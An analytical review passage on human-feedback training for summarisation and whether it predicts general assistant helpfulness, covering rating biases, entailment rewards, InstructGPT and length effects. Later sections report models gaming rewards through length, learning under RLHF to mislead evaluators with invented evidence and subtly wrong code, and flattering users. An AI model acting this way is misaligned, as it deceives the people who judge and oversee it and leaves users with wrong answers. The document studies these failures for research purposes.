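The reward model learns only which summary labellers preferred. If training used all seven votes, four of them for the inaccurate summary, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards would be log(4/3), or 0.29, in favour of that summary. With the usual single label per pair, there would be about a 57% chance that the inaccurate summary was labelled as better. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns a mixture of the labellers' different weightings without anyone having to specify what that mixture should be.

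A comparison also cannot show that both summaries are wrong. One pair that Stiennon and colleagues drew at random summarises a post by a vet's assistant who has tried many flea treatments. Only one, Comfortis, has worked, and the assistant worries about its side effects. One summary lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are learning to resist, and the other claims that nothing has worked. A preference between these two trains the reward model in the same way as a preference between two accurate summaries.

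### Counting facts

One way to make judgements less subjective is to ask smaller questions. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split each reference summary into atomic content units, short statements that each contain one fact. The researchers wrote the units themselves. Crowd workers then checked whether each unit was present in a system's summary, and the score is

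(units present in the summary) / (all units of the reference)

If the reference is "the mother sued her son over the house", the units might be "the mother sued her son" and "the lawsuit was about the house". "A woman took her child to court" expresses the first unit and scores 1/2, although it shares almost no words with the reference. "The son sued his mother" scores 0, but ROUGE would rank it higher.

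A longer summary has room for more units, so Liu and colleagues also report a version with a penalty. When a summary is longer than the reference, they multiply its score by

e^((1 − L)/α)

where L is the summary's length divided by the reference's length and α controls the strength of the penalty. At α = 2, a summary half as long again as the reference keeps 78% of its score. The researchers chose α so that the final score no longer correlated with length.

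They used this method to build RoSE, a collection of 22,000 judged summaries from 28 systems. Agreement between workers was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.22 when workers from the same pool rated overall how well each summary covered the article's important information.

Liu and colleagues then tested what those overall ratings measured. They collected three sets of 1-to-5 ratings from workers for summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles: one made without seeing the article, one made after seeing it, and one for similarity to the reference summary. Across 12 systems trained on news summaries, average ratings made with and without the article correlated at 0.93. Ratings made without the article correlated with summary length at 0.88, and those made with it at 0.83. Ratings made with the article barely correlated with the length-adjusted content-unit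 scores (−0.09).

The researchers repeated the ratings with four systems. BART and BRIO were trained on news summaries, and T0 was trained on many tasks, including news summarisation. The fourth was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which they gave only a request to summarise.

| System | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Rating by similarity to the reference | Content units present | Average words |
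|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Reference summary | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – | 54.9 |

People rated GPT-3's summaries highest whether or not they had read the article, but those summaries had the lowest share of content units. Length does not explain GPT-3's higher ratings than BART, because their summaries were equally long on average.

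The correlation could be high simply because a system that writes clear, informative summaries should do well whether or not the rater has seen the article. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at four workers individually. A worker's rating of a summary with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's rating without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summary with the article. This is fairly direct evidence that people's ratings partly reflect preferences unrelated to the article, though each worker had rated only about 20 examples.

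The ratings may be right even where they differ from the content-unit scores. The units come from the CNN/DM highlights, which often leave out an article's main point. GPT-3 may have included important facts that the highlights lacked, and the workers may have been right to reward it. The method also ignores false statements, so a summary that contains every unit plus an invented fact still gets a full score before the length adjustment. The method would not have settled the disagreement about the wedding-dress post.

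Whether ROUGE looks reliable also depends on what people are asked to rate. Across the 12 systems, the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and human ratings was 0.84 when people rated similarity to the reference, and −0.21 when they rated summaries against the article. This difference probably explains some of the earlier disagreement about whether ROUGE matches human judgement.

Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may overfit to unconstrained ratings, learning what people like in any text. Their results are consistent with this, but the comparison with GPT-3 cannot establish it because GPT-3 also differed from the other systems in size and pretraining.

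### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined whether overall ratings reflect accuracy across three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering "how to" questions. The published results combine summarisation with the other two tasks.

In one experiment, crowd workers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how much each error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source had much smaller effects, although misrepresenting the source is the most serious fault a summary can have.

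The workers also had trouble judging different faults separately. To check that they were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them. Whether a statement is true does not depend on the prompt, so a bad overall impression probably affected the more specific judgements.

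The second experiment varied tone. The models received hidden instructions to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers checked the outputs for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

| Tone requested | Misrepresents the source: crowd | Misrepresents the source: authors | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: authors |
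|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the crowd reported fewer errors, while the authors found more. The crowd reported factual errors at more than half the authors' rate when the tone was cautious, but at less than a tenth of their rate when it was assertive.

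Judging by their percentages, the authors checked only about 50 to 60 outputs for each tone. Their 15.2% and 19.3%, for example, correspond to about 9 and 11 outputs, so the apparent rise in true errors could be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. But the rates at which the crowd reported errors come from larger samples, and those rates fell by about two thirds from the cautious outputs to the assertive ones, with no sign that errors had become rarer.

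More assertive outputs received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with a model from Cohere, and found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same rated quality. They take this as evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but call it preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

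The effect may be weaker for summaries than for the other two tasks. A person who judges a summary already has the source text, while a person who checks a claim in a "how to" answer has to look it up. The experiment does not separate the tasks, so it cannot show how much weaker the effect is for summaries.

### Rewarding faithfulness directly

If people overlook unsupported claims, a program that detects them could supply the reward. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used textual entailment, which holds when a reader who accepts one text as true should also accept another. Their classifier, trained on an existing collection of labelled text pairs, estimates the probability that an article entails a summary. The reward is

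(1 − α) log P(article entails summary) − α log(π / π_start)

The second term is the usual KL penalty, and α sets the balance between the two. No labeller has to compare summaries, and the same classifier can score summaries of any kind of text.

The main test used XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the text to be summarised. The opening often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, so a model that imitates these openings learns to make things up. After training, 11 raters answered yes-or-no questions about summaries of 100 articles, and had to answer no for even a slight fault.

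| System | Fully supported, according to people | Covers the important content | Concise | Entailed, according to the classifier | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 27% | 62% | 35% | 64% | 21.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39% | 71% | 45% | 83% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 57% | 78% | 61% | 95% | 17.7 |
| Reference summary | 24% | 63% | 30% | – | – |

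The entailment reward more than doubled the share of fully supported summaries, and raters also found the summaries more relevant and concise. Rewarding accuracy alone did not lead the model to leave out important content on XSum, though it easily could have. This is probably because much of what the model removed was unsupported.

But the summaries lost some detail. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by changing astronauts "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, cut much more, earning its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the references,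 also fell, but this matters little because people judged only 24% of the references to be fully supported.

The classifier was also far more lenient than people, accepting 95% of the best system's summaries while people accepted 57%. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that was not in the article. The title might be correct, and the researchers suspect that the classifier relied on background knowledge. Training a policy on this reward does not discourage errors that the classifier misses.

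Roit and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's 2020 policy on TL;DR, using automatic scores alone and not asking readers which summaries they preferred. The classifier accepted 94% of summaries from their supervised baseline, 95% from OpenAI's policy and 99% from the model trained on entailment, which had an advantage because the same classifier had supplied its reward. Training on preferences seems to have added little faithfulness by this measure, but OpenAI's summaries were a third longer than the baseline's. If every extra word carried the same risk of error, lengthening the baseline's summaries by a third would lower its rate from 94% to about 92%. Relative to length, OpenAI's policy was therefore probably at least as faithful as the baseline.

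### News summaries and stronger models

A task stops being useful for comparing systems when all the good ones do about equally well. News summarisation came close to this point within a few years of the 2020 experiment.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions with T0 and BRIO on 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. All the articles were published in 2022, so that no system could have seen them in training. Three readers per article picked the best and worst of three summaries. The researchers deliberately did not define quality and asked readers what they would want to see while browsing the web.

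Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, even though these scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L than those of earlier systems. GPT-3's summaries of CNN articles were longer, at about 68 words compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, which may have contributed to the preference. They mentioned fewer people, dates and figures per 100 words but gave a fuller overview of the article.

The version of BRIO trained on XSum had learned from articles with the first sentence removed, so it produced very poor output about 30% of the time when given complete BBC articles. One such summary began "All images". The researchers replaced these failures before the test, so readers saw better summaries from BRIO than an ordinary user would have.

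In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge ten language models. The next table shows some of the results, with relevance rated from 1 to 5. All the GPT-3 models received an instruction without examples. Pegasus is an older system trained on each dataset's reference summaries.

| System | CNN/DM: faithful | CNN/DM: relevance | XSum: faithful | XSum: relevance |
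|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B | 76% | 3.50 | 80% | 3.52 |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, 350M | 88% | 4.26 | 81% | 3.87 |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, 6.7B | 97% | 4.59 | 96% | 4.34 |
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, 175B | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| Pegasus | 97% | 4.38 | 57% | 3.85 |
| Reference summary | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |

The ratings clearly separate models trained to follow instructions from the original GPT-3, which often ignored the request and wrote something irrelevant. They hardly separate the two larger instruction-trained models, although one has about 26 times as many parameters as the other. These two models scored 97% and 99% for faithfulness on CNN/DM, so a better model could hardly score higher.

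These percentages also depend on who judges. Zhang and colleagues report that 37% of XSum references were faithful, while Roit and colleagues' stricter raters accepted 24%. The samples differ, but crowd workers who miss small errors would make strong systems look better and more alike than they are.

A study that finds two strong summarisers equally good may simply have been too small to detect a difference. Liu and colleagues calculated how often a study would detect a real difference between two systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differed by 1 to 2 points. The chance was about 20% with 100 articles, the usual size, and about 50% with 500.

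Because the references were poor, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise some of the articles. Readers rated the best model's summaries about as highly as the writers', although the model copied more and paraphrased less. But some readers consistently preferred the model's summaries, and others the writers'. If half the readers choose the model 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, its win rate is 50%, the same as if nobody could tell the difference. Collecting more votes would not reveal a better summary, because the readers want different things. A single reward model would learn the average of their tastes or the taste of whoever did most of the labelling.

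### Summaries of scientific research

Specialist documents leave more room for error than news. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines one type of error, in which a summary draws a broader conclusion than the study supports. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults, and a summary might state that the drug reduces pain.

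Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5, with the original texts. When compared directly with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times more likely, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in probability when an event is common. If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, the ratio would imply 35% for the models, but if 30% did, it would imply about 68%, a little over twice the human rate.

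In 2025, newer models tended to do worse than older ones on science summaries. Models therefore still differed on this task, and a general ranking of ability would not have predicted their order. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

Ordinary preference comparisons might not expose overgeneralisation. Dropping "in 60 adults" makes a summary shorter and sound more confident, and a labeller will object only if they know why the qualification matters. Training on preferences could therefore encourage overgeneralisation, but comparing chatbots with human writers cannot isolate the effect of one stage of training. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the sampling temperature and testing how accurately models generalise.

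### How far careful labelling answers the criticism

The 2020 team argues that its labellers were trained, agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and provided a better standard than any automatic score then available. This is a good answer to the charge that preferences are mostly noise or carelessness. Hosking and colleagues, who used ordinary crowd workers, suggest using trained, well-paid annotators as a partial remedy. They also found that workers who had checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely, so the questions asked before a comparison can change its result.

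The policy beat its supervised baseline on the separate accuracy ratings from 2020, which also suggests that accuracy did not suffer. If the labellers had favoured coverage over accuracy, the policy's accuracy rating should have fallen.

Agreement between labellers and researchers is weaker evidence against bias, because both groups may like long or confident summaries. The 2020 procedure may even have given first impressions more influence, because labellers had to interpret each summary before they saw the post. They could form an opinion without the source, much like the workers in Liu and colleagues' study who rated summaries without the article. Nobody has tested whether this affected the labellers' choices.

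The comparison with automatic scores has a similar weakness. Stiennon and colleagues ranked the scores by how often they agreed with labellers, so a score that detected errors the labellers had missed would have ranked lower for it. They tested ROUGE, length, copying and probability under their supervised models, none of which is designed to check whether a source supports a claim. Their results do not show that preferences are a better guide to faithfulness than an entailment classifier.

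Better training also cannot settle how much coverage makes up for one small error. The 2020 team used its own judgement as the standard for quality, but acknowledged that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, it recommended hiring labellers from the groups that the model would affect. In an optional survey answered by 21 of its own labellers, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

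## Summarisation as a proxy for general helpfulness

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods could work on any task where people can compare samples, and listed dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music. That is a claim about where researchers could repeat the procedure. The proxy argument goes further, and a sympathetic reconstruction of it has three steps:

1. A model is helpful to the extent that people judge its outputs to be what they wanted.
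2. Comparisons of summaries measure how well a training method satisfies such judgements.
3. A method that does better on summaries will therefore do better on other requests.

The first step is reasonable but loose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured helpfulness mainly by labellers' preferences, but noted that the labellers had not written the requests and could misread what a user wanted. The second step is true for summaries. The third follows only if the qualities that make people prefer one summary to another also determine their preferences on other tasks.

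### How Reddit summaries differ from other requests

Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons of replies to general requests. The table compares InstructGPT's data with data from the 2020 Reddit experiment. The percentages come from labellers' annotations of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

| | Reddit summaries | InstructGPT |
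|---|---|---|
| The answer must stick to a supplied text | Always | 19% of prompts |
| Constraints in the request | The same length limit every time | 26% of prompts, of many kinds |
| Turns | One | One, though 8% of prompts come from chats |
| Longest output | 48 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Sensitive content | Some topics removed | 7% of prompts |

Ouyang and colleagues note that their prompts cover a much broader range of tasks than the earlier work on summaries, and that some concern controversial subjects. Stiennon and colleagues noted that readers can easily check a summary. The other objections in this part of the section are inferences from the two datasets, and neither team raised them against summarisation.

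A summary is judged against its source, so a faithful summary of a Reddit post repeats any false belief in it, whereas a helpful assistant should usually correct it. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain return from its altered state. They suspect that too few of their training prompts contained false premises. Training on summaries would not have taught the model to correct such premises.

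InstructGPT's results also show that labellers' preferences can diverge from truthfulness when there is no source text. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Yet the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The larger versions did improve on this test. When they had to stick to a supplied text, they made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

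Giving a model the same instruction every time also hides faults in how it follows different ones. Even people who want a summary ask for it in different ways. The InstructGPT paper's examples include a summary for a second-grade pupil and a summary of a customer service chat that must mention every complaint. InstructGPT sometimes struggled to write a summary with a specified number of sentences, and it did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as a list of ten films from the 1930s set in France.

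A 48-token summary leaves little room for hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and they think the reward model may have learned to favour hedging in general.

Refusals are probably the largest omission when summarisation stands in for general helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The resulting model, InstructGPT, usually did what it was told, so it was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to complete a sentence respectfully (average automatic toxicity scores of 0.196 and 0.233) and more toxic when told to be as biased and offensive as possible (0.400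 and 0.285). Ouyang and colleagues call this willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation. Summarisation experiments use a single harmless instruction, so they cannot distinguish a model that follows instructions well from one that follows them too readily.

InstructGPT also gives an incomplete picture of an assistant. Its training treats each prompt as a separate episode that ends after one reply, so it provides little more evidence than the Reddit experiment about how a model behaves over a long conversation.

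### How often people asked for summaries

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent through the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
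| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

A small share does not by itself make summarisation a bad proxy, since a rare task could still predict performance on common ones. But it does limit how much better summaries can contribute directly. Suppose a model won 85% of comparisons on summaries and only half of all the others. Its overall win rate would be

0.042 × 85% + 0.958 × 50% = 51.5%

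An assistant that people clearly prefer must therefore be better at much else besides summarising.

Summarisation's share also depends on whether it is measured in prompts or tokens. Summarisation prompts were the longest of any type, averaging 424 tokens, because they included the text to be summarised. They made up about 10% of all prompt tokens. Rewriting, summarisation, classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text together accounted for 19% of requests, which matches the share that labellers separately marked as having to stick to the input.

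For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks. The researchers also removed near-duplicate prompts, took at most 200 from each user and left out requests from finished products. The table fairly describes what InstructGPT learned from, but it is a poor guide to what people ask of a chat assistant or a coding agent today.

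### From summaries to InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best evidence that summarisation worked as a testbed. Four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarisation paper also worked on InstructGPT, and they kept most of the procedure, including the reward model's loss, PPO and the KL penalty. They again worked closely with their labellers.

The data changed most. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good replies for roughly 13,000 prompts, and these were much better training material for the supervised baseline than Reddit users' own summaries. The reward model learned from replies to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000. The researchers also chose labellers partly by testing how well they recognised sensitive content, a skill that had mattered less for summaries of everyday posts.

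Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt instead of comparing two. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36 comparisons. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each of nine replies appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect training on the same text eight times. The researchers then processed all the pairs from each prompt together, so the model had to score each reply only once. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation.

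Another problem came from the breadth of the new task. Reinforcement learning made the policy worse at several standard language tests, a loss that the researchers call an "alignment tax". A model that only summarises has no other skills for its users to miss, so the 2020 experiment gave little reason to look for this. The remedy was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time, by maximising

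average of [r − β log(π / π_start)] over customers' prompts + γ × average of log π over pretraining text

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty. The second, weighted by γ (set to 27.8), rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The next table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in their prompts.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
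|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need simple reasoning (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Raising β to 100 times its usual value still did not undo the losses in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model on customers' prompts, which evidently did not protect skills that those prompts seldom required.

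The main result resembles the one from 2020, when a small model trained on human preferences beat a supervised model about ten times its size. Here labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT also won 73% of comparisons with a supervised model of the same size trained only on the labellers' demonstrations.

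That last comparison partly provides the test that Stiennon and colleagues could not afford, because this time the supervised model imitated good examples. But the final policy learned from both kinds of labelling, as in the book experiment.

The researchers also addressed another weakness of the 2020 study, in which the same people had supplied the training data and judged the models. They hired a second group who had supplied none, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In a further test, they divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and of those left out with 69.6% accuracy.

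The wider range of tasks did not lead to more disagreement either. The training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the second group 77.3%, close to the 73% among researchers judging summaries in 2020. The pairs of outputs were different, so these rates are only roughly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that general requests are too subjective for the method.

### Comparison with public language tasks

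Ouyang and colleagues also trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples for each. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, and T0 includes news summarisation. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

InstructGPT differed from these models in both its data and its training method, so its lead could come from either. The supervised baseline gives a cleaner comparison because it also learned by imitation. The T0 model won only 27% of comparisons against it, and the FLAN model 30%. For these customers, training on about 13,000 demonstrations of replies to varied requests therefore worked better than training on a million examples from public datasets.

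The researchers suggest two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and, to some extent, summarisation and translation, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests. The datasets also contain less varied inputs. Both reasons count against using any single standard task as a proxy, although the experiment tested imitation, not training on human comparisons of summaries.

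### What InstructGPT leaves open about the proxy

OpenAI collected new comparisons on new prompts for InstructGPT, so InstructGPT could have succeeded just as well even if the quality of a model's summaries were unrelated to the quality of its other replies, as long as the training procedure suited both. Its success shows that one procedure worked on two tasks. To be a proxy for general helpfulness, summarisation would have to rank several methods correctly.

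The paper comes close to containing the necessary data, since it compares several kinds of training at three sizes. But the only scores it gives specifically for summaries are ROUGE-L scores, and these would have been a poor guide. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, the supervised baseline scored 0.225 and InstructGPT 0.220, even though labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT's replies. The highest score of all, 0.235, belonged to a supervised model with 6 billion parameters. (The published table prints identical scores for CNN/DM and TL;DR across all twelve models, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.)

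These scores are evidence against ROUGE, but not against human judgement of summaries. To test the proxy, the researchers would have needed people to compare the same models' summaries. If 4.2% of the 3,196 prompts in their test set asked for summaries, there were about 134 such prompts, enough to estimate a win rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Length as a route to reward

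Limits on length can hide how a policy earns its reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings other than summarisation. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with human preferences. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write both better and worse replies, so nobody had to label them.

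The researchers grouped outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each band after training with PPO. If a policy only writes longer answers, its outputs move to higher-scoring bands but the average within each band stays the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
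| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within bands of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer outputs. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack did better partly because its starting model already wrote outputs close to the length limit, so the rest of PPO's improvement had to come from other changes.

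If so, the 48-token limit gave the Reddit experiment a similar advantage. Length explained only about a third of the larger policy's lead over its supervised baseline, though that figure is for human preferences, not reward. A researcher who had seen only tightly limited summaries could easily have underestimated how much a policy would rely on length when allowed to write more. This is an inference, because Singhal and colleagues did not test summaries.

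They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Here L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and one of 100 tokens scores 0.64. The table shows how often model judges preferred each system's answers to those of the supervised baseline.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
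| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The automated judges' bias toward long answers does not fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight baseline answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did worse. Removing the KL penalty produced longer answers and lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty stops the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to add more description instead. No people judged these outputs, so it is unclear how far human readers would agree.

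A reward model's accuracy reveals little about its length bias. The larger Reddit reward model was 13 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always chose the longer summary. On RLCD, the reward model led the same rule by 17 points, yet length still accounted for 73% of the gain in reward. The bias was also difficult to remove. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

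### Persuasive wrong answers

Length is easy for evaluators to see, but they cannot see the failure studied in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which a model becomes better at convincing people without becoming more correct.

In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs for difficult problems, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write tests and run the code. Earlier readers with no time limit had established the right answers to the questions, and thorough sets of tests determined whether the programs were correct.

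The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators also tended to rely on a few simple tests.

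| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The clearest evidence comes from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, with the general reward, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the original model's answers and 70.2% of the trained model's. With the specific reward, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and on programs it rose by 18.3 points.

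The trained question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers and made consistent arguments with subtle reasoning errors. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

The programming result is less surprising than the other two, because Wen and colleagues deliberately left most of the tests that define a correct program out of the reward. They defend this choice by showing that the reward's correlation with evaluators' judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). All the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have done better. However, the general reward model was trained on ordinary preference data, and nobody had designed it to mislead.

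Readers of the passages had the source in front of them, as the Reddit labellers did, but they lacked the time to read it all. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,800 words and takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so most of them could have read only a fifth of it. A 500-token Reddit post takes less than two minutes. Summaries in the Reddit experiment were easy to check because the posts were short. Summaries of long reports judged in a hurry might have led to the same failure, though Wen and colleagues did not test this.

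### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. Comparisons of Reddit summaries would probably not have exposed this fault. In a conversation, the person judging a reply is often the one it flatters, whereas a labeller comparing summaries did not write the post, has no stake in it, and is not shown any opinion about their own plans or ideas.

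Wen and colleagues list sycophantic, assertive and wordy answers among the flawed kinds that people tend to approve of. Ouyang and colleagues had noted a related conflict of interest in 2022, which is that a business that builds on a model may want people to spend as much time as possible on its service, even if those people don't want that. Both problems weaken the first step of the proxy argument, because someone can approve of a reply that does not serve them well.

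### What the 2020 team anticipated

Much of this criticism does not apply to Stiennon and colleagues, who chose summarisation only for "short-term progress". They contrasted an inaccurate news summary with a car that imitates human drivers to illustrate how much more mistakes could matter elsewhere. In its post on the experiment, OpenAI adds that training from feedback is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be".

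OpenAI also said the next problem to solve was how to train models on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, such as answering questions that would take a person a lot of research. It suggested giving evaluators tools, perhaps including other models, to help them judge faster and more accurately. Four years later, Wen and colleagues also called for more research on assisting evaluators.

In their 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could use human feedback to train a model to manipulate people's beliefs or make them dependent on the technology. Wen and colleagues found that models learned to mislead even under ordinary training.

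Summarisation experiments also showed early versions of later failures. In 2019, models that copied from their source text produced the same kind of gap between approval and quality that Wen and colleagues later found, and the Reddit reward models of 2020 favoured longer summaries. Researchers who knew these experiments had good reason to look for both problems elsewhere.

Summaries were a poorer guide to how serious the problems would become and whether the same remedies would work. The 2020 team dealt with careless labelling through training, feedback and hourly pay. Wen and colleagues also trained their evaluators, tested their skills and paid them more for correct judgements, but this could not make up for having too little time to check a persuasive answer.

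### Evidence that would settle the question

A direct test would start from one pretrained model and train it with each of at least five methods twice, once on comparisons of summaries and once on comparisons of responses to general requests that exclude summarisation. People would judge both sets of results. Existing studies that compare methods on Reddit summaries and dialogue come close to this design, but they rely mostly on model judges and cover a narrow range of requests.

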